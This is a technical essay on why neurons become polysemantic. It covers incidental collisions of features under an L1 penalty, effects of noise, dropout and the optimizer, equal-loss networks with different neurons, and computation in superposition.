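An input containing only feature i produces the hidden activations h = wᵢ. Its output for feature i is ‖wᵢ‖², which should be 1, and its output for any other feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ), which should be 0. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute activations, known as an L1 penalty. Here that sum is the sum of the absolute weights of feature i, written ‖wᵢ‖₁. The total loss is therefore

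L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ].

The reconstruction is perfect if every feature's direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron meets these conditions. So does giving one neuron a weight of 1 for dogs and −1 for airplanes, because the dot product is −1 and the output ReLU turns it into 0. The penalty is the same in both cases, since each feature has a single weight of size 1. The loss is therefore the same whether the two features share a neuron or have separate ones. A neuron can hold at most two features in this way, because two out of any three would have weights of the same sign, and so a positive dot product.

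### How one neuron wins

To see which of these solutions training reaches, we need the forces on a feature's weights. Differentiating the loss and dropping a common factor of 4, which only rescales λ and the training time, gives

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

The first term lengthens the direction until its length is about 1. The second pushes it away from every direction it overlaps positively. The third moves each nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, λ, regardless of the weight's size.

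Suppose for now that the other features have no influence, so the second term is zero. Let wᵢₐ be the weight of feature i on neuron a. Its absolute value changes at the rate

d|wᵢₐ|/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₐ| − λ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)(|wᵢₐ| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²).

The upward push is proportional to the weight, and the downward push is constant. Weights above the threshold θ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero.

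For example, if a feature has weights of size 0.7, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35 on four neurons, and λ is 0.0125, then the squared length is 0.975 and the threshold θ is 0.0125/0.025 = 0.5. Only the first weight is above the threshold, so it grows, at a rate of 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005, while the other three shrink, the smallest fastest.

The threshold rises as this happens. The length of wᵢ changes slowly compared with the individual weights, so we can treat it as constant, which requires (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)‖wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖wᵢ‖₁. Substituting this into the formula for θ gives

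θ ≈ ‖wᵢ‖² / ‖wᵢ‖₁.

This is an average of the absolute weights in which larger weights count for more. It lies between the smallest and the largest, so the largest grows and the smallest shrinks. The condition no longer depends on λ. Each time a small weight reaches zero, the average rises above the next smallest. In the example, the process ends with one weight of about 0.994 and three zeros. Lecomte and colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic.

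The gap between any two nonzero weights of a feature keeps growing, so their order never changes. As long as other features don't interfere, the feature always ends up on the neuron where its initial weight was largest. That neuron's lead is small at first. The initial weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√m, which gives each feature's weight vector a length near 1. With m = 1,024 neurons, a feature's largest weight typically starts at about 0.1 and accounts for only about 1% of the squared length.

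The penalty λ determines how long a feature takes to settle on one neuron. Lecomte and colleagues showed that the sum of a feature's absolute weights starts near √m, then falls in proportion to 1/(λt), where t is the training time, and reaches 1 when t is around 1/λ. The number of neurons that still have nonzero weights for the feature is roughly the square of this sum. With 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, the values they used in a numerical simulation of a single feature, that number would start to fall at a time of about 300 and reach one at about 100,000. λ also has to be well below 1/√m, or the penalty would reduce all the weights to zero at the start.

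### Counting the collisions

Two features collide if the same neuron is the strongest for both. The other features then matter, through the second term of the equation.

The directions influence each other only modestly at first, because random directions in m dimensions have dot products close to zero, typically about 1/√m in size, and only positive dot products exert a force. If every direction has a squared length of 1/2 and m = n, the force that lengthens a direction is about twice as strong as the combined interference along it, and adding neurons widens the difference. Positive overlaps also shrink exponentially, over a time of order 1, long before the penalty has determined the winners.

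Interference becomes important later, when two features have each lost most of their weights and still share a neuron. If neuron a is the only one on which both have a nonzero weight, their dot product is wᵢₐwⱼₐ, and the effect of the interference depends on the sign of this product.

If the signs are the same, the collision is malign. The interference shrinks wᵢₐ with strength |wᵢₐ|wⱼₐ² and wⱼₐ with strength wᵢₐ²|wⱼₐ|, so the force is stronger on the smaller weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the forces are 0.096 and 0.144. Interference alone would keep the difference between the squared weights constant, so these weights would end at about 0.45 and 0. If they started out almost equal, both would fall nearly to zero, and the neuron might end up representing neither feature. A feature that is pushed off this neuron has to be represented by one of its remaining neurons.

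If the signs differ, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the two features don't interfere with each other. In this case, called a benign collision, both features end up on the same neuron, which becomes polysemantic.

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. By symmetry, each pair has a probability of 1/m of starting with the same strongest neuron, and half of these collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

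n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m.

For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Fraction of neurons shared | Fraction of features that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 512 | 32 | 6% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained the network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. At the end of training, every weight was either 0 or close to 1 or −1. The number of polysemantic neurons was inversely proportional to the total number of neurons, as predicted, and the predicted factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate too.

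It is a little surprising that the estimate works when m = n, because three or more features then often start on the same neuron, and counting pairs exaggerates the result. Of 256 neurons, only about 40 would start out as the strongest for at least one feature of each sign. But features that lose malign collisions have to move elsewhere. Each neuron has one place for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, so there are 512 places for 256 features. If the displaced features move to free places at random, the probability that both places on a given neuron are filled is (256/512) × (255/511), or almost exactly 1/4, which brings the total back to 64. The displaced features probably don't move quite at random, and Lecomte and colleagues said that they had no firm theory of how the three forces interact.

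By the same formula, doubling the number of neurons, m, only halves the expected number of shared ones. That number doesn't fall to 1 until m reaches n²/4, which is about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000 features. If a shortage of dimensions causes the sharing instead, n neurons, one per feature, are enough to end it.

### The same geometry without the shortage

A benign collision has the same geometry as the pairs of opposites that form when dimensions are scarce. Someone who looked only at the two colliding features could not tell them from a pair that a narrow layer had packed together to save space.

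In the network with 1,024 neurons, about 16 neurons hold two features each, 224 hold one, and 784 hold none. Putting two features on one neuron frees another neuron for a third feature, but this network already has hundreds of unused neurons. With only one feature present at a time, sharing a neuron neither helps nor hurts the network.

According to Shi and colleagues, recovering more than m features from a layer with m dimensions would show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. They also point out that overlap between features could still help a layer with spare width, since the benefit depends on the data and the loss as well as the width.

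### What the penalty contributes

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* did not see why the model needed an L1 penalty. Benign collisions don't hurt the model's performance with or without the penalty, since the two features never appear together. The commenter expected removing it to produce "a complicated mess" in which every neuron responded to a great many features.

Lecomte and colleagues agreed that every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature. But without the penalty the layer has no privileged basis, so there is little point in asking which features a particular neuron represents. The loss requires only that any two directions be at least 90° apart, and they thought it unclear whether to call that polysemantic. The penalty makes the neuron axes special, so the question of which features a neuron represents has an answer.

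This reply seems right, and it also narrows the result, because the random directions already overlap before the penalty has any effect. Two random directions of length 1 have an average squared dot product of 1/m, and the dot product is negative for half of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The squared negative overlaps therefore add up to about n(n − 1)/4m at initialization. The total is the same at the end of training, when there are about n(n − 1)/4m shared neurons, each with a squared overlap of 1. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, this total is about 16, and the penalty in effect concentrates it from some 16,000 pairs with overlaps too small to notice into 16 pairs that overlap completely.

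Another reader asked whether the directions were really aligned with the neurons, and suggested that a hidden layer with its own nonlinearity would make a more principled demonstration. Lecomte and colleagues cited the final weights, all near 0, 1 or −1, as evidence of alignment. They had already listed the L1 penalty on activations as a limitation, since few people train networks with one and most privileged bases in modern networks have other causes. The mechanism matters for real networks only if something else can have the same effect as the penalty.

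### Noise, dropout and the optimizer

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop version of their work, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues name noise in the network as another possible cause of incidental polysemanticity. A short calculation shows how noise can favour concentrated weights even without a regularization penalty.

Suppose we add noise ξ to the hidden activations, independently for each neuron, with mean 0 and variance σ². Reading a feature along the direction w then picks up an extra error of w·ξ. The variance of this error is σ²‖w‖², which is the same for all directions of a given length, so variance alone can't make the neuron axes special. The fourth power can. If the noise has kurtosis k,

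E[(w·ξ)⁴] = σ⁴ [ 3‖w‖⁴ + (k − 3) Σₐ wₐ⁴ ].

For a direction of length 1, the sum of wₐ⁴ is largest when all the weight is on one neuron. If k is below 3 (negative excess kurtosis), concentrating the weight therefore reduces the average fourth power of the error. The simplest such noise takes only the values σ and −σ, which gives k = 1. The average is then σ⁴ if the feature is on one neuron, 2σ⁴ if it is spread equally over two, and close to 3σ⁴ if it is spread equally over many. It rises because spreading the feature adds up many independent errors, and occasionally most of them have the same sign and produce a large total error.

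The network trains on squared error, so the fourth power matters only indirectly, through the output ReLU. If an absent feature's direction has a negative overlap of −c with the feature that is present, its readout is −c + w·ξ, and the ReLU outputs zero unless the noise w·ξ exceeds c. With two-valued noise and c = σ/2, the average squared error is 0.125σ² if the absent feature is on one neuron and about 0.21σ² if it is spread over many. With c = σ, these errors are 0 and about 0.075σ². Positive overlaps favour spreading, but interference soon removes them. Normally distributed noise (k = 3) favours no axis, and noise with heavier tails tends to favour spreading.

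Noise can also favor sharing a neuron when sharing and separating would otherwise do equally well. If two features have separate neurons and only the first is present, noise adds an average squared error of σ² to the first output and σ²/2 to the second, because the ReLU passes only the positive half of the noise. If the features share a neuron with opposite signs, the second output is ReLU(−1 − ξ), which is zero as long as the noise is smaller than 1. Sharing thus lowers the total error from 1.5σ² to σ² even though there is a spare neuron, so in this version of the model it isn't purely accidental. A suitable negative bias on the outputs would remove this advantage when the noise is bounded, so the advantage may not mean much for larger networks.

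Noise in other places can have quite different effects. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added normally distributed noise to the inputs of networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer. A network with 10,000 neurons learned to keep most of them off for any given input, and a smaller fraction were active as the noise increased. A neuron that is off passes no noise on, so the neurons developed negative biases and specialized in distinct, highly variable features of the data. Bricken and colleagues suggested that training with noise might help remove polysemanticity, but we can't tell from pressure towards sparse activations alone whether features will share neurons.

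Dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, also affects how features line up with neurons. The forum post *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output model* describes adding it to the narrow layer of the original toy model. With two neurons and features present with probability 0.2, feature directions were spread evenly when there was no dropout. They pointed away from the neuron axes at low dropout rates and aligned with them at rates above about 50%. Pointing away makes some sense, because a feature on a single neuron disappears whenever dropout removes that neuron, while a feature spread over two usually keeps part of its signal. The effect largely vanished when features were dense, and the author could not explain why. These experiments show that dropout can affect how features line up with neurons, but they used fewer neurons than features,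 so they don't test whether features still collide when there are more than enough neurons.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also single out the axes. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so rotating a layer's coordinates before training leads to the same model. Adam, the optimizer that many language models use, scales each coordinate's step using that coordinate's past gradients. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a rotated model trained with Adam ends up different, and traces the privileged basis in language models to this property. An L1 penalty is therefore only one of several possible sources of special axes. For a winner-take-all race, each feature also has to gain from moving onto a single axis.

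### Features that occur together

The most serious objection is that every training input in the model contains a single feature, so the two features in a benign collision never appear together and so never cancel each other out. The first reader above predicted that if features appeared independently and often enough, polysemanticity would drop sharply, probably to zero after long training.

Lecomte and colleagues accepted that the result would be sensitive to this. They still considered the assumption fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together. They expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate in most cases. Both sides agreed that somebody should measure the effect.

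Let q be the fraction of a feature's inputs that also contain a particular other feature, which for independent features is the probability p. On those inputs, a negative overlap does as much harm as a positive one does on single-feature inputs. So if directions keep a length near 1, training pushes opposed directions apart at a rate proportional to q, while the penalty concentrates the weights at a rate proportional to λ. As a rough estimate, while both processes are still under way, we would expect benign collisions to survive if q is far below λ and to become much rarer if q is far above it. If features appear independently in one input out of 100 and λ = 0.0001, q is 100 times λ, so benign collisions should be much rarer.

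Longer training may not remove the remaining collisions. Suppose the penalty has reduced every weight on a spare neuron to zero. Reversing the signs of all the weights on one neuron never changes the network's output, so the reconstruction error has no slope in any direction that starts to use the spare neuron. The penalty does have a slope there, and it pushes any small new weight back to zero. The two features therefore stay on the same neuron, however often they occur together and however much the loss would fall if one of them moved. The network is then stuck in a local optimum, which Lecomte and colleagues mentioned as a possible consequence of incidental polysemanticity.

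The replication that trained 20 features in 20 dimensions partly addresses this question. Its features appeared independently, it had no L1 penalty, and the overlaps disappeared with longer training. This result is expected under the reader's argument, since without a penalty nothing holds the overlapping pairs in place. The missing experiment would keep the penalty and the spare neurons, vary how often features appear together, and count the shared neurons at the end of training.

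The direction of the effect may also depend on the kind of network. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyzes sparse autoencoders, which rebuild another network's activations as sparse sums of learned directions. In that setting, a unit is more likely to mix two features that often occur together, whether or not they are positively correlated. A sparse autoencoder is penalized for each active unit, so representing both features with one unit reduces the penalty. The opposite prediction can still hold for features that push one neuron in opposite directions, because they cancel each other when both are present.

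*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) presents a related theory, deriving conditions under which the best linear autoencoder gives each variable its own neurons, assuming that activations are never negative and large ones are penalized. The variables separate if the combinations of values that occur are spread widely enough, even when the variables are not statistically independent. Data with only one feature at a time contain no combinations in which two features are present, so they are an unusual case for this theory. Where the theory predicts mixed neurons, mixing is the best solution, so finding mixed neurons in a network trained on such data would not show that chance put the features together.

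### Neurons that cannot go negative

Benign collisions depend on negative activations. The model's hidden layer allows these, but a neuron with a ReLU would output 0 for the feature with the negative weight, so that feature would be lost. Two features that activate the same ReLU neuron must both produce positive values, which in this model is a malign collision that training breaks up. Neuron 55 of InceptionV1 is a ReLU neuron that responds positively to both cats and cars, so the mechanism as demonstrated cannot explain it.

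Lecomte and colleagues suggested that a collision can also be harmless if the two features never occur in the same context, because later layers can use the context to tell which one is present. Suppose neuron 1 has activation 1 for a cat or a car, neuron 2 has activation 1 for a street scene, and cars appear only in streets and cats only elsewhere. The next layer can compute cat = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and car = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). A cat at home gives h = (1, 0), so cat = 1 and car = 0. A car in a street gives h = (1, 1), so cat = 0 and car = 1. An empty street gives h = (0, 1), so both outputs are 0. The network recovers both features exactly, even though neuron 1 responds to each with the same sign.

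This is a more plausible account of a neuron like 55, but it also requires that the context signal be available and that the next layer learn to use it before interference drives one of the features off the neuron. The arrangement fails whenever the contexts mix. For example, a cat in the street would produce the output for a car. Lecomte and colleagues sketched a toy model of this kind in a working note. Their count of n²/4m shared neurons applies only to features with opposite signs, and it is not an estimate of how often a layer of ReLU neurons would end up with such pairs by chance.

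## Networks with equal loss and different neurons

Lecomte and colleagues chose a loss for their model that is the same whether or not features share a neuron. A year earlier, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had found a similar equality in networks that were not designed to have it. Their networks differed only in learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes, and all reached the same loss. But in one network about half the neurons responded to a single feature each, while other networks relied heavily on neurons that responded to most of the features.

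### Decoding mixed features

The task has 512 features. Each is present with probability 1/64, so an input contains eight on average, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix mixes the 512 strengths into 64 numbers. The network receives only these 64 numbers and has to recover the original 512. It has one hidden layer, with a bias and a ReLU on each neuron. A second layer of weights turns the activations into 512 outputs. The loss is the squared error.

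The input is compressed before it reaches the network, unlike in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so the number of neurons, m, can vary without changing how much information the network receives. With 1,024 neurons, the network has two for every feature.

To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues present each feature alone at strength 1 and compute

r = (largest activation) / (sum of the activations over all 512 features).

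A neuron's score, r, is its largest activation for any single feature divided by the sum of its activations for all features. A neuron with activation 1 for one feature and 0.01 for each of 50 others scores 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A neuron counts as monosemantic if r is above 0.999, meaning all the other features together contribute less than 0.1% of the total. The threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons score almost exactly 1.

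A neuron needs a negative bias to score this high. Suppose its weights match the pattern that one feature leaves on the 64 inputs, scaled so that this feature alone gives the neuron an input of 1. Any other feature then gives it a random input, positive or negative, with a typical size of 1/√64 = 1/8, so with a bias of zero the neuron responds to about half of the other 511 features. The largest of these unwanted inputs is usually just under 0.4, so a bias of −0.4 removes nearly all of them. In the trained networks that Jermyn and colleagues examined most closely, the monosemantic neurons did start to respond when their feature reached a strength of about 0.4.

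### Equal losses

With 1,024 neurons and biases that started near zero, higher learning rates produced more negative biases and more monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how those networks solve the task.

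Every batch used newly generated inputs, so networks with equal loss did not differ in how much they overfit. The paper also describes the losses as slightly lower at higher learning rates, so they may not be exactly equal, but that difference would count against sharing.

Jermyn and colleagues weakly believed that the different solutions were separate local minima. If a path of equal loss connected them, the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept drifting after the loss stopped falling, and mostly it did not. The number did keep rising when some features were much rarer than others, which they attributed to the rarest features taking a long time to learn and hardly affecting the loss. A network may therefore still be gaining monosemantic neurons after its loss has levelled off.

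### Steering training with the bias

Since monosemantic neurons had negative biases, Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all the biases near −1. At the start of training, a neuron's typical input from the layer below is about √p, or 1/8, which is too small to outweigh the bias. No neuron activates, so the gradient is zero and training can't begin. They therefore applied a little weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly pulls them towards zero. Once a neuron's strongest inputs outweigh the remaining negative bias, the neuron activates and ordinary training begins. Presumably this favours monosemantic neurons because each neuron first responds only to the few inputs that suit it best.

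They turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks are minima of the original loss. These networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was as low as before or slightly lower. The exact starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −√p. Above that, the number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly. Very rare features needed slower decay, because otherwise the biases rose before the network had learned much.

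An L1 penalty on the activations gave similar results, but it can hurt performance if it is too strong. It also changes the loss and therefore which solutions are best, whereas the starting bias changes only which solution training finds.

### The neurons that stay polysemantic

Even the cleanest networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons with positive biases. They had about one such neuron per input, with 65 for 64 inputs, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128. The collision formula n²/4m also gives 64 for 512 features and 1,024 neurons, but this is a coincidence, because the formula does not involve the number of inputs.

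These neurons raise each output slightly in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature. This is useful because the monosemantic neurons output zero for weak signals, but a weak signal is occasionally a real feature, so the best estimate is a little above zero. The positive biases mostly keep the neurons in the range where the ReLU has no effect, so together they compute something close to a linear map. A linear map of 64 inputs has rank at most 64, which explains why more of these neurons would add almost nothing. The map is close to a projection of rank 64, which returns the 512 features at an average of 64/512 = 0.125 of their strength. Jermyn and colleagues measured slopes between 0.09 and 0.16. They did not know why the band was always slightly wider than the number of inputs.

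These neurons respond to many features because they compute something that depends on all the features at once. This explains their responses without assuming that the network has too few neurons or that the features came to share a neuron by chance.

### When sharing affects the loss

Jermyn and colleagues compared networks whose biases started negative with networks whose biases started near zero, and the second group became more polysemantic. Adding neurons produced more monosemantic neurons, and it lowered the loss until there was about one neuron per feature. With 16 to 128 neurons, the two groups had indistinguishable losses. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss, and with more than 512 they had slightly lower loss. This suggests that sharing neurons between features helps modestly when neurons are somewhat scarce, as superposition theory predicts.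 Jermyn and colleagues tentatively drew the same conclusion.

Wider layers also need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by giving each neuron only a few random connections from the start, but the loss rose substantially. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They trained a dense network almost to convergence, split each neuron into several, divided the original neuron's inputs among the new ones, and continued training with the same total number of nonzero weights. In one test, a network with eight neurons had to detect whether any of eight combinations of inputs was present. Its accuracy was 78.7% without splitting, 88.7% with random splits and 99.4% when the splits followed the combinations. The gains were generally larger where neurons were scarcer. Sharing neurons between features can therefore be the best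 option for a network with too few neurons, even if it would perform better with more.

In another of Jermyn and colleagues' tasks, the features could be negative and the network had to output their absolute values. The layer had 2,048 neurons, four for every feature. Training often led to neurons that responded to several features, even though the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. Producing those networks reliably took a negative starting bias and either a high learning rate or slow decay.

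In the decoding task, neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common, unlike in Elhage and colleagues' networks, where rarer features shared neurons more. The increase began at about 16 features per input, and at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. This is probably because the input itself mixes the features. When too many are present, the network can only estimate them roughly, and a broad, nearly linear response probably works as well as any other.

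### What the equal losses explain

If one run has widely shared neurons and another reaches the same loss without them, an advantage of sharing can't explain why the first run has them. The difference has to come from the path training took, which here depended on the learning rate and the starting bias.

This inference has limits. Training follows the slope of the loss at every step, so sharing neurons may have lowered the loss early on and then persisted. The comparison is also between whole networks, and removing one feature from one neuron of a polysemantic network would probably raise its loss, because the other weights have adjusted to the mixture. The equal losses appeared in a task with plenty of neurons, so they don't explain why features share neurons in a layer with too few.

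The training path matters here in a different way than in the collisions described earlier. These networks had no sparsity penalty, and their polysemantic neurons typically responded to hundreds of features instead of two. The learning rate and average starting bias affect how many neurons are polysemantic, but unlike random starting weights, they do not single out any pair of features. A different random draw would probably change only which neurons respond to which features.

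### Why the learning rate matters

*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible reason why higher learning rates produce negative biases. In the paper's task, one of d input coordinates carries a signal, all of them carry noise, and the network has to report the sign of the signal. Here too, a negative bias helps cut off the noise.

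They approximated early training with a model in which the loss depends on the sum of the second-layer weights multiplied by the neurons' average activation, which falls as the bias falls. Shrinking either factor lowers the loss. With small steps, the sum of the weights soon reaches zero, and the bias then stops changing. With large steps, the sum keeps overshooting zero, and the bias falls further whenever the sum is not zero. The bias switches sharply from staying close to zero to becoming clearly negative when the step size passes 8π/d², which is about 0.0006 for d = 200.

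Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that large steps led networks to sparse representations without any penalty term, a related effect. Neither result fully explains the equal losses. In Ahn and colleagues' task, larger steps also improved test accuracy, and Jermyn and colleagues used a different loss and optimizer. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) also notes that the analysis focuses on the initial phase of training.

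### Later comparisons

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output for every input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so it encodes a single picture, and any hidden neuron's complete behaviour can also be drawn as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people evolved images by choosing the variations they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The evolved network largely kept independent aspects of the picture separate, while the trained network mixed them and also split single aspects into disconnected pieces. The example is striking, but it rests largely on visual inspection, and evolution had shaped the first network's connections and activation functions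 as well as its weights.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that few of the representations that solve a given problem are clean. If so, training may find a mixed one simply because there are more of them, even if mixing has no advantage and no features collide. The optimizer can matter too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), training on the same skull with a more exact version of the Muon optimizer gave both a lower loss and a cleaner representation. Some of the mixing may therefore come from incomplete optimization, in which case the losses were not really equal.

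Other experiments changed performance along with the representation, so they are weaker evidence on this question. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that higher learning rates gave image classifiers sparser activations and neurons more selective for one class. The classifiers also became more accurate on images where misleading patterns from the training data no longer held. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, two digits at a time. The representations of different digits overlapped more with the optimizer Adam than with the optimizer Shampoo, and the Adam network's performance on earlier digits also fell faster. Training against adversarial examples, which are inputs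 altered to cause errors, reduces superposition in toy models, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that these models drop more features.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, came closer to holding performance fixed. They arranged the units of an image transformer on a grid and penalized differences between the weights of neighbours. A weak penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.4% compared with 61.2% without it, and the average monosemanticity score stayed at about 0.23. A penalty ten times stronger lowered accuracy to 59.6% and concentrated the units that mattered most for a class, but the score barely changed. Because the score measured how selectively a neuron responds to 100 image classes, it could have missed neurons that became more selective for textures or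 parts.

Researchers can also change a network's neurons after training without changing its function. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups the images that activate a neuron most strongly by which earlier neurons contributed. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several new units, roughly one for each group, whose sum exactly equals the original neuron's input. The new units are more monosemantic, and the network's output is identical. But the method adds units, so it does not show that the original layer had room to keep the features apart.

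## Whether networks compute with shared neurons to save space

The networks in which limited width makes sharing neurons useful mostly just store features and reproduce them. Layers in real networks also compute new features from old ones, such as "dog in snow" from "dog" and "snow". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish storage from computation in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. For storage, nearly perpendicular directions are enough to keep interference small. In computation, a shared neuron applies its nonlinearity to a mixture of features, and later layers have to recover functions of the separate features from the result. Researchers call it computation in superposition when a layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

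Elhage and colleagues studied a small case, a network that outputs the absolute value of each input:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Each feature is now between −1 and 1 when present. Without sharing, computing its absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network trained with three features and six neurons had exactly this form. With 100 features and 40 neurons, separate pairs can serve only 20 features. Each neuron responded to a single feature when p was 0.3 or more. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at p = 0.1, and at p = 0.001 all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At values of p between these two, many neurons had one main feature and several minor ones, so someone who looked only at their strongest activations would have thought they were monosemantic.

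Elhage and colleagues traced how some of the shared neurons work. One neuron might compute h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), with an output weight of 1/2 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. If only feature 2 is present, with value −1, then h = 1/2. The neuron adds the correct value of 1 to output 2 and an unwanted 1/4 to output 1. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, then h = 2, so output 1 again receives the correct value of 1, but output 2 receives an unwanted 4. A second neuron, which responds to positive x₁, subtracts at least 4 from output 2, and the final ReLU removes anything negative. The subtraction can also remove a correct response to feature 2, but only when both features are present.

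This shows that training can find shared computations, but not how much the network gains from them. Making the features sparser also changes the task, and Elhage and colleagues note that losses on different tasks are not comparable.

### What computation costs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues worked out how far sharing could go in principle. Their features are either on or off, with only a few on at once, and the network has to compute the logical AND of every pair. One neuron can compute one AND, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so with a separate neuron for each pair, 100 features would need 4,950 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair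 gives the AND of that pair. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but rarely enough that the average stays accurate.

For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons then needs to grow only as the eighth power of log n. But Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem implies little about layers of a realistic size.

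There is also a lower limit on the number of neurons, which Adler and Shavit (2024) derived by a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider an architecture that, with suitable weights, can compute any k pairwise ANDs in any order. The k outputs have k! possible orders, so the weights must hold about k log k bits. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least on the order of √(k log k), and Adler and Shavit give a construction that comes close to this limit. Storing the k results takes only about log k dimensions. Ignoring constants, a million outputs take about 20 dimensions to store and 4,500 neurons to compute.

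Computing thus takes far more neurons than storing, but 4,500 is still much less than a million, so a network short of neurons could gain a lot by sharing them. The two results don't conflict, because the limit applies to an architecture that must handle every such list, while a single fixed task, such as computing all the pairs, can need fewer neurons.

### What a random layer already computes

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights and no biases makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. One can read the AND of features 1 and 2 by taking the average activation of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracting the average for the neurons whose weights have different signs.

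This is easy to check when no other feature is on and the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If only feature 1 is on, both groups of neurons have an average activation of 0.40, so the difference is zero. If both features are on, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The averages are then 0.80 and 0.33, and rescaling the difference gives 1. Other active features add noise, but the error shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

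This makes it risky to infer a purpose from what we can read out of a layer. Researchers often test for a function with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict it. Probes could find thousands of ANDs in a layer with far fewer neurons, even though training had selected none of them. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe may be weak evidence that the network uses what the probe detects. They also see the theorem as a reason to expect computation in superposition in practice, because training would not have to build the ANDs from nothing. The two views are compatible, since training could start with functions that are readable by chance and strengthen the ones that lower the loss, but we can't identify those with a probe alone.

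Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the same task, with 100 features and usually three on at a time. In most of these networks, each neuron's weights took two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent order. Every neuron contributed to every output. This happened even when the network had a neuron for each of the 4,950 pairs of features, enough to solve the task perfectly with separate neurons. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. Training the first layer as well improved the loss only by a constant factor.

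A shortage of neurons can't explain the sharing in the widest of these networks. A collision between two features can't explain it either, because every neuron serves all the features. Newgas trained with some weight decay, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights, so the shared solution may still have had the lower total loss. If so, sharing helped keep the weights small rather than save neurons.

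### The compressed-computation dispute

A fair test of whether sharing saves neurons compares solutions with and without sharing on the same task. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, using a network with 50 neurons and 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the target was x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carried x past the neurons to the output, so the neurons apparently had to supply only ReLU(x).

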